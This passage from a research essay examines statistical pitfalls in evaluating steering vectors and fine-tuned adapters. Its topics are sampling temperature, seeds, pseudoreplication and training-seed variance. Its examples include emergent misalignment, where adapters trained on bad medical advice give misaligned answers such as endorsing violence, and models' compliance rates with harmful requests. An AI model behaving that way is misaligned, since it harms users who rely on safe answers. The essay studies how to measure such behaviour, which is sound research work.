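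Matching the most common label is also different from estimating a rate. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time and refuses otherwise. With more samples, the evaluator becomes more certain that the most common label is "refuse", but that label doesn't show the 30% rate. A steering vector that cut the rate from 30% to 10% would appear to have no effect. Similarly, an intervention could reverse a model's behaviour without changing the stability index, which is 0.9 both for a request with 18 refusals and 2 compliant answers and for one with 2 refusals and 18 compliant answers.

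An evaluator who wants only the overall rate may not need repeated answers, because many of the errors on individual requests cancel out in the average. In Larsen's study, Llama complied in 5.9% of its answers. One answer to each of 876 requests would estimate that rate to within about 1.6 points, even after allowing for the choice of requests. This seems to contradict Larsen's warning that benchmarks reporting only overall pass rates may depend heavily on the seed.

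Flip rates also depend on the number of answers. A request that a model complies with 5% of the time flips in 23% of sets of five answers and 64% of sets of twenty. So researchers can't compare flip rates between studies with different numbers of seeds.

The results at temperature 1 are hard to interpret for another reason. Full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%, but Larsen cautions that the models may have written less coherent answers that didn't engage with the request, rather than become safer. The judge had no label for incoherent text, whereas the emergent-misalignment test used a coherence threshold.

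*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found the opposite trend in one Gemma model, whose failure rate rose with temperature from about 5.5% at temperature 0. The study describes most answers as "safe and coherent", so it may have counted incoherent answers as failures. If so, the same loss of coherence could raise the failure rate in this study and lower the harm rate in the other.

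None of Larsen's models had a steering vector or an adapter, so the study measures baseline noise and doesn't directly measure the effects of either. It does show why counting changed labels is a poor way to measure an effect. At temperature 1, some labels will change between two runs of the same model, so some will also change between a steered and an unsteered run even if the vector does nothing. These chance changes go in both directions and largely cancel out in the difference between the two runs' label rates, but they all add to a count of changed labels.

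### Temperature and seed on hosted models

Evaluators can choose the temperature for models they run themselves, but often not for the newest models that companies host. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings whenever a model's reasoning is on, and developers can't turn reasoning off in some models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, as Opus 4.7 did.

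| Hosted models | Can users change the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.7 | No |

Users encountered similar limits on some earlier models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that GPT-5 nano accepted only the default temperature of 1. For Claude models that let users set the temperature on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's *Request and Response* gives a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1.

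Seeds are even less dependable. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same answer for the same seed, and its API reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks the seed setting as deprecated.

When a model's temperature is fixed, evaluators can only sample repeatedly at the default setting, which is also the setting users get. OpenAI disables log-probabilities as well as temperature on its reasoning models, so evaluators can't use the main alternative to sampling there. Comparisons of hosted and open models may therefore mix decoding settings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), for example, used greedy decoding for open models and the provider's default sampling for frontier models, so a gap between the two groups could come partly from the decoding.

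These limits affect steering research mainly through the judge, the model that scores the answers. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so researchers do it on open models, where they control the temperature and seed. But the judge is often a hosted model. If its temperature is fixed, researchers can't remove its scoring noise by setting the temperature to 0, and need to score each answer several times instead.

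### A second adapter

Even a perfect estimate of a rate describes only the adapter that produced the answers. Sampling noise averages out because the model makes a fresh draw for every answer, but a training seed fixes one set of weights that affects all the answers. Wang makes this point in an appendix. The usual formula for the noise in an average assumes that the seed acts independently on each question, which is true of sampling seeds but not of training seeds.

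For a claim about a training recipe, the variance of an estimate from one adapter is roughly

V_training + V_prompt/N + V_sampling/(NK)

Adding prompts or answers shrinks only the last two terms. Suppose adapters trained by the same recipe have misalignment rates that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher could collect 100,000 answers from one of them and know its rate almost exactly, but the average rate for the recipe could still be 10 points higher or lower. The researcher couldn't detect this gap from that adapter's data, because estimating V_training requires training at least one more adapter.

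## The case for making the intervention again

On the strictest view, researchers who make a claim about a training recipe need to train several adapters with different seeds, and those who make a claim about a steering method need to extract several vectors from different examples.

### A thousand answers from one adapter

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one case as separate cases. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term with an example about maple leaves rotting in a lake. An ecologist wants to know whether the leaves rot faster at a depth of 1 metre than at 10, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. If a significance test finds a difference, it shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert found this kind of error in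 48% of the ecological field studies that used such tests.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates the mistake with an example in which a researcher measures two rats ten times each, and the true average for all rats is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true value. Averaging the measurements for each rat first leaves two numbers and an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. That interval is too wide to be useful, but it is wide because two rats reveal very little about rats in general, and measuring the same two more often wouldn't help.

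The same thing happens with adapters. Suppose two recipes both produce adapters with an average misalignment rate of 20%, and the training seed makes individual adapters vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher trains one adapter with each recipe and collects 1,000 answers from each, all to different prompts. Under a standard test that treats the answers as independent, any difference above 3.5 points is significant. But two adapters often differ by more than that because of their seeds alone, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that the recipes differ about 63% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 answers from each adapter, the error rate rises to about 88%, because the larger sample makes it easier to detect differences caused by the seeds.

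Spreading the same number of answers over more adapters gives a much more precise estimate of a recipe's average rate. The standard error is 5.2 points with 1,000 answers from one adapter, but 2.6 points with 200 answers from each of five. The analysis should then reduce each independent run to one number and calculate the statistics from those numbers, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises for computing experiments in general.

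*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that adding training examples improved an adapter's test score by a significant margin at one training seed, but that the improvement disappeared when the researchers retrained with new seeds.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Much of the concern about training seeds in language models goes back to experiments in 2019 and 2020 on BERT, an early Google model that researchers fine-tuned to classify text. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these results now matter mainly as history and as a demonstration of what can happen.

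McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training data, differing only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. On the training task's development set, which contains new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

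The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. A model can often do well on the training task by assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other sentence. This fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the copies, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50%. Someone who had trained only one copy might have concluded that BERT learns some syntax from this task, or none, depending on which copy it was. Even an average over five copies would have had a standard error of 7.6 points.

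Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the two things that a training seed usually controls, the initial weights and the order of the data. They combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, for 625 training runs per task. On one task, a smaller version of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy varied across all runs with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Changing only one of the two produced nearly as much variation, with a standard deviation that averaged 6.6 points when only the data order changed and 6.7 when only the initial weights changed.

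The BERT results help in judging experiments that accidentally fix either the initial weights or the order of the data. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the three training seeds changed the initial weights but not the data order. According to the paper, a corrected experiment should give only slightly wider error bars. The BERT results suggest that this is reasonable, although nobody knows whether they carry over to such a different model.

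Dodge and colleagues also showed how much picking the best seed can raise a score. Their best run on that task scored 77.3%, compared with 70.4% in earlier published work with the same model. On a paraphrase task, their best BERT run beat the published scores of three newer models. A researcher who trains several adapters and reports only the most striking one will exaggerate the recipe's effect in the same way.

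Some of the runs had failed outright and did no better than always giving the most common label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, traced these failures to vanishing gradients. The gradients are the signals that tell the training algorithm how to change each weight, and in failed runs they were close to zero in the model's lower layers, so those layers barely learned. The researchers' remedy was to take smaller steps at the start of training and to go through the data 20 times instead of three. They compared the standard recipe with theirs over 25 seeds:

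| Task (scores out of 100) | Standard recipe: mean | Standard recipe: standard deviation | Revised recipe: mean | Revised recipe: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The remedy removed most of the spread on two of the tasks. The improvement on the third is probably larger than it looks, because many of the standard recipe's runs were alike only in having failed. Their mean of 50.9 was below the 53 that a model would get by always giving the most common label. Some variation remained even among successful runs, and Mosbach and colleagues found that runs with almost the same training loss (the error that training tries to minimize) could differ noticeably in accuracy on new examples.

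### Behaviour that the training data leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over another, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one it produces. The models can behave very differently on other kinds of data.

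To test this on BERT, D'Amour and colleagues took five copies pre-trained with different seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored within about one point of each other on the training task, but their scores on many of the harder tests varied much more. Scores on the training task were also barely correlated with scores on the test of shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues had used (rank correlation 0.07). D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a result on one of the harder tests describes a particular trained model and not the method that produced it.

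I think the strongest argument for retraining adapters is that many claims about them concern behaviour that the training data don't determine. An adapter trained on bad medical advice gets a low loss if it makes bad medical answers more likely. It could do so by learning to give bad advice about medicine or by learning to give bad advice about everything, since both fit the training examples. The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. Two adapters could therefore have identical loss curves and give equally bad medical advice, yet differ widely on the test for emergent misalignment.

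A steering vector's side effects can also depend on which contrast pairs it was made from. A formality vector might come from pairs that contrast professional emails with texts to friends, but emails and texts also differ in length and subject. A different set of pairs would mix these differences in different proportions, and the resulting vector might have different side effects even if it made the model equally formal.

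The argument shows only that behaviour can vary between seeds. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, five of the six broad categories of test sentences gave fairly consistent results. All 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences such as "the senators were helped by the managers". The training data had not taught them to handle these sentences, but something that all the copies shared, perhaps their pre-training, led them to the same mistake. An effect can also be stable in direction but not in size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models more harmful with every seed, although in the most extreme case the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

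### The cost of retraining

The most common objection to repeating the intervention is practical. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. A second full fine-tune of a very large model may not be feasible.

The objection is weaker for adapters, which have far fewer weights to train, and weaker still for steering vectors made by subtracting averages, which need no training. Even one more run can be very informative. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, reports that one additional training run overturned five conclusions already written down.

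Dodge and colleagues suggest stopping unpromising runs early to save computing time. That makes sense for someone who wants one good model, but discarding those runs hides part of the variation from anyone who wants to know how a training recipe usually turns out.

The computing needed for pre-training limits how general a claim can be. Five adapters trained on the same base model show how the recipe works on that model, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the pre-training seed also affected behaviour. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT 25 times and released all the copies. A researcher can apply an intervention to each copy and compare it with the same copy left unchanged, which shows whether the effect depends on one particular base model. Each copy took about four and a half days to pre-train on 16 of Google's specialized chips. Pre-training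 a large current model 25 times is not realistic, so most researchers have to limit their claims to the base models they used.

### Claims that need only one adapter

Sometimes the claim is about one adapter. A company about to release a fine-tuned model needs to know how that model behaves, and training four more would give it evidence about models that nobody will use. Hurlbert likewise accepts the significance test in the lake example as valid evidence about the two spots. One adapter can also prove that a behaviour is possible. If a single adapter trained on bad medical advice endorses violence when users ask about politics, the training recipe can produce that behaviour, even if nobody knows how often it does.

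Some researchers argue that one run is also enough when the effect is overwhelming. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of models trained to be tutors, the tutoring collapsed in 100% of cases. The researchers trained only one adapter at each rank, without fixing the seed, but they consider a fluke implausible because the collapse occurred at every rank and on 200 new cases. The results across ranks are good evidence, because each adapter started from its own random weights, which makes them a rough replication. The 200 new cases were run on the same adapters, so they show that the collapse doesn't depend on the choice of test cases, but not that it would happen again if the adapters were retrained.

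### Faulty training and newer models

A large spread between seeds may only mean that the training was badly set up, as the work by Mosbach and colleagues suggests. Researchers should rule this out first, which is often easy because the training loss of a failed run hardly falls. But a better training setup would probably not have removed the variation that McCoy and colleagues found. They used the smaller version of BERT, which Mosbach and colleagues confirmed was stable in fine-tuning, and none of the 100 copies had failed on the training task.

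Large recent models may also vary less from run to run. They have learned much more before fine-tuning begins, and a standard LoRA adapter initially leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so every run starts with the same behaviour. Some reported results have small spreads. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points in the accuracy of LoRA adapters on four tasks, over three seeds. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of the final training stage gave accuracies of 67.2%, 67.7% and 69.2% on trivia questions.

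Neither result is strong evidence about emergent misalignment or other side effects. The LoRA adapters were for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, and the three trivia runs shared the same earlier training stages, so they don't capture variation from those stages. More importantly, both studies measured accuracy on the kind of task the models were trained for. The 100 copies of BERT were just as consistent by that measure, which did not predict how much they would differ on the swapped sentences.

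## Whether temperature changes the size or direction of an effect

A researcher can train five adapters with different seeds but test them all at one temperature. At another temperature, the same adapters might show a larger, smaller or even opposite effect. Simple algebra explains how this can happen when a model chooses one token, and four steering studies give an idea of how much it matters for real answers.

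### One choice between two tokens

Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, only one of which shows the behaviour of interest. As before, let m be that token's logit minus the other's, here called the margin, and suppose a steering vector or adapter adds d to it. At temperature T, the effect on the probability of the behaviour is

effect(T) = σ((m + d)/T) − σ(m/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

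The log-odds of a behaviour with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). For this choice, they are m/T without the intervention and (m + d)/T with it, so the intervention shifts them by d/T, which doubles when the temperature T is halved.

The effect on the probability itself is less regular, because a given shift in log-odds moves the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. The examples below use invented numbers, with the same push of d = 1 on two different prompts:

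| Temperature | Effect when m = −2 | Effect when m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | +1 |
| 0.2 | +0.01 | +0.85 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.46 |
| 1 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
| 2 | +0.11 | +0.12 |

When the margin is −2, the other token still leads after the push, so greedy decoding shows no effect. With sampling, the effect in this case is largest at a temperature of about 1. When the margin is −0.5, the push changes which token leads, so greedy decoding shows the largest possible effect, and sampling at temperature 1 shows about a quarter of that.

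Under greedy decoding, a push of d changes the answer only if the margin was between −d and 0. Sampling spreads the effect over many more prompts but makes it smaller on each. If the prompts' margins are evenly spread over a wide range, these differences cancel out. For example, with margins spread evenly from −10 to 10 and d = 1, greedy decoding changes the answer on 5% of prompts, and the average effect at temperature 1 is also 5 percentage points. A test with a good mix of easy and hard questions could therefore show nearly the same average effect at every temperature.

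The average depends much more on temperature when the margins are similar across prompts. This could easily happen in a safety test, where the model may strongly prefer the safe answer to almost every prompt. Greedy decoding would then miss the effect.

### Averages that change sign

With only two tokens, temperature can't reverse the effect on a single prompt. A positive d always makes the behaviour more likely, although greedy decoding may hide the change. An average over several prompts can reverse, however, if the intervention pushes them in different directions. This example is also invented:

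| Temperature | Prompt with m = −3, d = +2 | Prompt with m = 0.2, d = −0.4 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 1 | +0.22 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.07 |

The average effect changes sign at a temperature of about 0.62. Two research groups could therefore test the same vector on the same prompts and reach opposite conclusions if one used greedy decoding and the other sampled at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, the strong push leaves the answer unchanged because the model was far from changing it, while the weak push flips it because the model was nearly undecided.

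Researchers can check for this risk by measuring the change in margin on each prompt, as Braun did. If nearly all the changes have the same sign, the average is unlikely to reverse.

With three tokens, changing the temperature can reverse the direction of an effect even on a single prompt. Suppose the behaviour's token has a logit of 0 and two rivals each have a logit of 1. The intervention adds 1 to the behaviour's token and 1.5 to one of the rivals. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the behaviour falls from 6.3% to 4.5%, because the strengthened rival takes most of the probability. At temperature 2, the unchanged rival keeps a larger share, and because the behaviour's token has gained on that rival, the probability of the behaviour rises from 23.3% to 24.3%.

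### What long answers add

Each token in a long answer has its own margin. The margin at the fiftieth token depends on the previous 49 tokens, which depend on the temperature, so the rule that log-odds shift by d/T applies to each token but not to the behaviour of the whole answer.

Measurements in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* suggest how quickly texts can diverge. Without steering, a 1-billion-parameter model chose its most likely token at 96.3% of steps at temperature 0.2 and 77.6% at temperature 1. Its answers averaged 35 to 37 tokens, so it chose a less likely token about once per answer at temperature 0.2 and about eight times at temperature 1. After each such choice, steering acts on a different text.

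Higher temperatures tend to make text less coherent, and strong steering can do the same. Together they might produce gibberish at settings where neither would alone. This affects the measurement because many tests discard incoherent answers.

*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports an experiment with one model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and another fine-tuned on scatological ones. Each model gave 1,200 answers. The judge rated 918 of the first model's answers as coherent, and 54 of these as misaligned. For the second model, it rated 1,039 as coherent and 47 of these as misaligned. The misalignment rates were 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, but 4.5% and 3.9% of all answers. Discarding incoherent answers therefore more than doubled the gap between the models.

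As temperature increases, the misalignment rate could rise as a share of coherent answers but fall as a share of all answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at each of two temperatures. At the lower temperature, 950 answers are coherent, and 57 of those are misaligned. At the higher temperature, 700 are coherent, and 49 of those are misaligned. The misalignment rate rises from 6.0% to 7.0% of coherent answers, but falls from 5.7% to 4.9% of all answers.

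### Effects that kept their direction

The uncertainty-guided steering method, called USteer, has one of the clearest temperature sweeps. It doesn't use a fixed steering vector. At every token, it calculates which small change to the activations in the last few layers would make the model more confident in its likeliest token, and then makes that change. The researchers tested it on 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They ran five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, in addition to their main test with greedy decoding:

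| Temperature | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9% | 54.1% | +3.1 |
| 0.2 | 50.4% ± 0.5 | 53.6% ± 0.4 | +3.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.2% ± 0.3 | 52.2% ± 0.4 | +2.0 |
| 0.8 | 47.8% ± 0.3 | 50.4% ± 0.2 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 45.4% ± 0.4 | 48.8% ± 0.3 | +3.3 |

The model became less accurate as the temperature rose, but steering helped at every setting. The gain stayed between 2.0 and 3.3 points and didn't steadily rise or fall with temperature. The smaller gain at temperature 0.5 may be real for these questions, since it would be roughly 2.0 ± 0.5 given the variation between seeds, compared with 3.3 ± 0.5 at temperature 1.

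The researchers call the gains under sampling statistically significant, but the ± figures in the table cover only sampling noise. The wider intervals for the greedy results cover prompt noise. The sweep is therefore good evidence that steering helps on these 1,221 questions, but weaker evidence that it helps on new ones.

USteer also complicates the comparison between temperatures because it makes the model's output less random. At temperature 1, it raised the share of steps at which the most likely token was sampled from 77.6% to 81.1%. The unsteered results at temperatures 0.8 and 1 suggest that the model would reach the same share without steering at a temperature of about 0.89, where its accuracy would be about 46.8%. Reduced randomness could therefore account for about 1.4 of the 3.3 points of accuracy gained at temperature 1. It couldn't explain the gain under greedy decoding, which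 has no sampling randomness to remove, so the gains at temperatures 0 and 1 may have different causes even though they are similar in size.

The same issue arises for any method that changes how varied a model's answers are. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026), which uses steering to increase variety, compares its method with ordinary sampling at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1. This comparison can show whether steering does anything that changing the temperature would not.

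In a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, an effect shrank but kept its direction. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered the model towards short-term or long-term choices. They made their vector from 400 questions by subtracting the average activations for short-term answers from the average for long-term answers. They then tested it on 100 new questions, each with one short-term and one long-term option. Negative strengths push the model towards the short term and positive ones towards the long term.

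The main experiment used greedy decoding. The researchers then repeated part of it at temperature 0.8, with five sampled answers per question. The results for layer 44, where steering had the largest effect on choices, were:

| Steering strength | Long-term choices, greedy | Long-term choices, temperature 0.8 | Answers with no clear choice, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 33.7% | 40.6% ± 1.9 | 2.4% |
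| 0 | 76.8% | 74.3% ± 1.8 | 6.6% |
| +128 | 93.1% | 91.4% ± 1.8 | 12.2% |

At temperature 0.8, all three rates are closer to 50%, as the two-token formula predicts. Their order is the same as under greedy decoding, but the gap between the strongest negative and positive steering falls by about a seventh, from 59.4 points to 50.8. Mráz and Shenk nevertheless conclude that sampling preserves the magnitudes as well as the order.

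Nearly all of the shrinkage came from steering towards the short term. Compared with no steering, the effect of −128 shrank from −43.1 points to −33.7, while the effect of +128 hardly changed, from +16.3 to +17.1. Testing only positive steering would have shown almost no influence of temperature. The margins of error cover only sampling noise, and with 100 questions the exact amount of shrinkage is uncertain.

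The choice rates also leave out answers in which the software could not identify a choice. Positive steering produced about five times as many of these as negative steering. In the worst case, where every unclear answer at +128 was short-term and every unclear answer at −128 was long-term, the gap at temperature 0.8 would still be 38 points. The missing answers therefore can't explain the direction of the effect, but they make its size less certain.

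Mráz and Shenk ran a second test with money, in which the model chose between a sum now and a larger sum later. They combined 768 prompts into an indifference multiplier, which estimates how many times larger the later sum must be before the model is willing to wait. At layer 40, the results were:

| Steering strength | Multiplier, greedy | Multiplier, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 7.84 ± 0.34 |
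| 0 | 2.67 | 3.22 ± 0.22 |
| +128 | 1.12 | 1.18 ± 0.02 |

Here temperature changed the unsteered model's answers proportionally more than those of either steered model. Negative steering multiplied the required sum by 3.1 under greedy decoding but by only 2.4 at temperature 0.8, mostly because the baseline was higher at that temperature. Comparing sampled steered answers with a greedy baseline would give a factor of 2.9, which is wrong for both settings.

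### Why log-probabilities don't fill the gap

Logits can replace a temperature sweep for a choice between two tokens, but Mráz and Shenk's results suggest that log-probabilities can't do the same for longer answers.

The researchers measured how far steering at each layer moved the model's choices under greedy decoding. They also measured how far steering moved the difference in average log-probability per token between the two options. In both cases, they compared the best positive strength with the best negative one:

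| Layer | Change in long-term choices (points) | Change in log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 | 0.158 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 0.175 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 0.183 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 0.399 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 0.813 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 0.824 |

Layer 48 is the best layer by log-probability, but its change is only about 1% larger than layer 44's. Layer 44 is by far the best by choice, and steering there moved more than twice as many choices as steering at layer 48. The same two layers came first on another set of 300 questions, where the changes in choices were 36.5 points for layer 44 and 14.6 for layer 48.

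A researcher who picked the layer by log-probability would therefore have chosen one with a much weaker effect on what the model writes. Each option is several words long, so the average can again fail to reflect the token that determines which option the model writes. Without the margin at that token, there is no simple way to calculate what would happen at a different temperature.

### Changes too small or too noisy to interpret

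The medical experiments in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* cover more temperatures, but they are harder to interpret. The researcher tried to correct mistakes on medical exam questions by adding vectors that point from the activations of wrong answers towards those of correct ones. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the steering strength was the same in all of these runs:

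| Temperature | Number of questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,273 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 100 | −2.7 |
| 0.7 | 100 | −1.3 |
| 0.8 | 300 | −6.7 |

The 100 questions behind this table are too few to tell changes of this size apart from zero, so the apparent trend from a small benefit under greedy decoding to harm at 0.8 may be due to chance. In the main run at temperature 0.1, steering changed about 11% of all answers from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong. At those rates, with 100 questions and one answer to each, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about ±9 points. The results at 0.3 and 0.7 are probably somewhat more precise, since their decimals suggest that the model answered each question three times.

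So the three small runs are consistent with no effect, a useful improvement or the harm seen at temperature 0.8. Unsteered accuracy was 55.0% under greedy decoding, 60.7% at temperature 0.3 and 56.7% at 0.7, a range larger than any of the three steering effects.

The interval for the run at temperature 0.8 excludes zero, but unlike the main run, that run scored the majority answer from three attempts at each question, both with and without steering. A majority vote can enlarge or shrink an effect, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Individual answers were also less accurate with steering, by 7.9 points, so the vote didn't cause the harm.

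The researcher suggests that steering did more damage at temperature 0.8 because more random sampling amplified it. Another result in the same study makes this doubtful. On 300 questions, a fixed steering vector with the same strength lowered accuracy by 8.0 points (p = 0.018), probably at temperature 0.1, the study's stated setting for steering tests. If that vector was of the same kind, steering can do this much damage at a low temperature too, and the choice of questions may explain more than the temperature.

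The study doesn't specify which kind of vector that test used, which matters because a vector shared across all types of mistake lowered accuracy by 12.1 points in the main experiment. Running the same vectors on the same questions at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.8, with the same scoring, would distinguish between these explanations.

Temperature can also affect the vector itself. When the researcher made new medical vectors from answers written at 0.1 instead of 0.8, their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.41 at the layers that best distinguished right from wrong answers. Using fewer answers or a different mix of mistakes did not explain the low similarity, because vectors recalculated from the original data with those changes kept a similarity above 0.98. The sweep varied the temperature at which the steered model wrote its answers, but not the temperature used to make the vectors,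 so it did not test whether vectors made at 0.1 would work better at 0.1.

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) provides even less evidence about temperature. The study steered the tense of sentences, such as past or future, and their aspect, such as "is driving" or "has driven". It used greedy decoding to make steered and unsteered sentences easier to compare. Efficacy was the share of outputs that had the desired grammar, contained a verb and didn't repeat themselves too much. When the models could write any sentence, efficacy was 94% for tense and 66% for aspect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 96% and 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

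Because steering can make text degenerate, Klerings and colleagues also tried nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7. They report inconsistent effects on efficacy and degeneration, which supports their conclusion that a different decoding method doesn't reliably prevent degeneration. They give no figures, so readers can't tell how much efficacy changed.

It is reasonable to expect a mixed result, because random sampling can break the loops that greedy decoding often gets stuck in but can also introduce an unlikely word that disrupts the rest of the sentence. Klerings and colleagues also searched for the layer and strength that gave the highest efficacy under greedy decoding. If they kept those settings for nucleus sampling, some loss of efficacy would be unsurprising, because the best strength at temperature 0.7 may be different.

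### Emergent misalignment at other temperatures

All four of these studies concern steering. A brief search found no study that tested the same adapter for emergent misalignment at several temperatures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual misalignment rates are sensitive to the small set of test questions, the choice of judge and the scoring thresholds. Temperature may well affect them too.

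An average effect is unlikely to change sign with temperature when an intervention shifts almost every prompt in the same direction. Haseeb and Tahir's adapters showed this consistency on 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, which the researchers scored in addition to their ten validation pairs. The medical and finance adapters made the misaligned answer relatively more likely in all 50 pairs, and the sports adapter did so in 49. However, the researchers also selected these pairs from the medical adapter's answers, which may have favoured positive shifts.

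The size of the effect at other temperatures is much harder to guess. Suppose an adapter gives misaligned answers 30% of the time at temperature 1. If the chance is about 30% on every prompt, the most likely answer to most prompts is probably aligned, and the misalignment rate under greedy decoding could be close to zero. If the adapter is almost always misaligned on 30% of the prompts and almost never on the rest, the greedy rate would probably stay near 30%. The average rate at temperature 1 is the same in both cases, so researchers would need the rate for each prompt to distinguish them.

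A direct test would take fairly little compute because it needs no new training. Haseeb and Tahir collected 1,344 answers from each adapter at temperature 1, eight for each of 168 prompts. Repeating this at three other temperatures would take about 4,000 more answers per adapter. It would also take the same number from the original model, because its misalignment rate may change with temperature too.

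## Whether adapters differ more between training seeds than between samples

The temperature experiments test one version of an intervention under different decoding settings, so they can't show how another adapter, trained by the same recipe with a new seed, would behave. Researchers have begun to measure this on recent models, and their results differ. In one study, three retrained adapters scored within one point of each other, while in another the scores differed by almost eight points.

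Whether training seeds matter more than sampling seeds depends partly on how many answers the researchers collect, because extra answers reduce only the sampling noise. Sampling noise may easily exceed the variation between training seeds with one answer per prompt, but it rarely will with hundreds. It is therefore more useful to compare the spread between training seeds with the size of the effect the researchers claim.

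### Three runs of one Greek recipe

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* has the clearest example of a large spread. The researchers trained the same rank-32 adapter three times on 59,107 Greek examples with written-out reasoning. Only the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples changed. All three adapters answered the same 1,000 questions under greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause any of the differences:

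| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek in the reasoning (maximum 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores had a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The researchers had spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets and recipes, and all of those differences were smaller than this range. The usual error bar, about ±3.4 points, does not reflect this spread because it covers only the choice of 1,000 questions.

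Most of the loss at seed 43 was in logic. The average covers mathematics, common sense and logic, and if each has equal weight, the 20.6-point fall in logic between seeds 42 and 43 accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score averages the share of correct answers in each category. In one case, a change of seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while the other two categories stayed the same. That alone would lower the logic score by about 22 points. The researchers attribute the drop to a shift in the model's dividing line between "true" and "unknown", not to worse reasoning.

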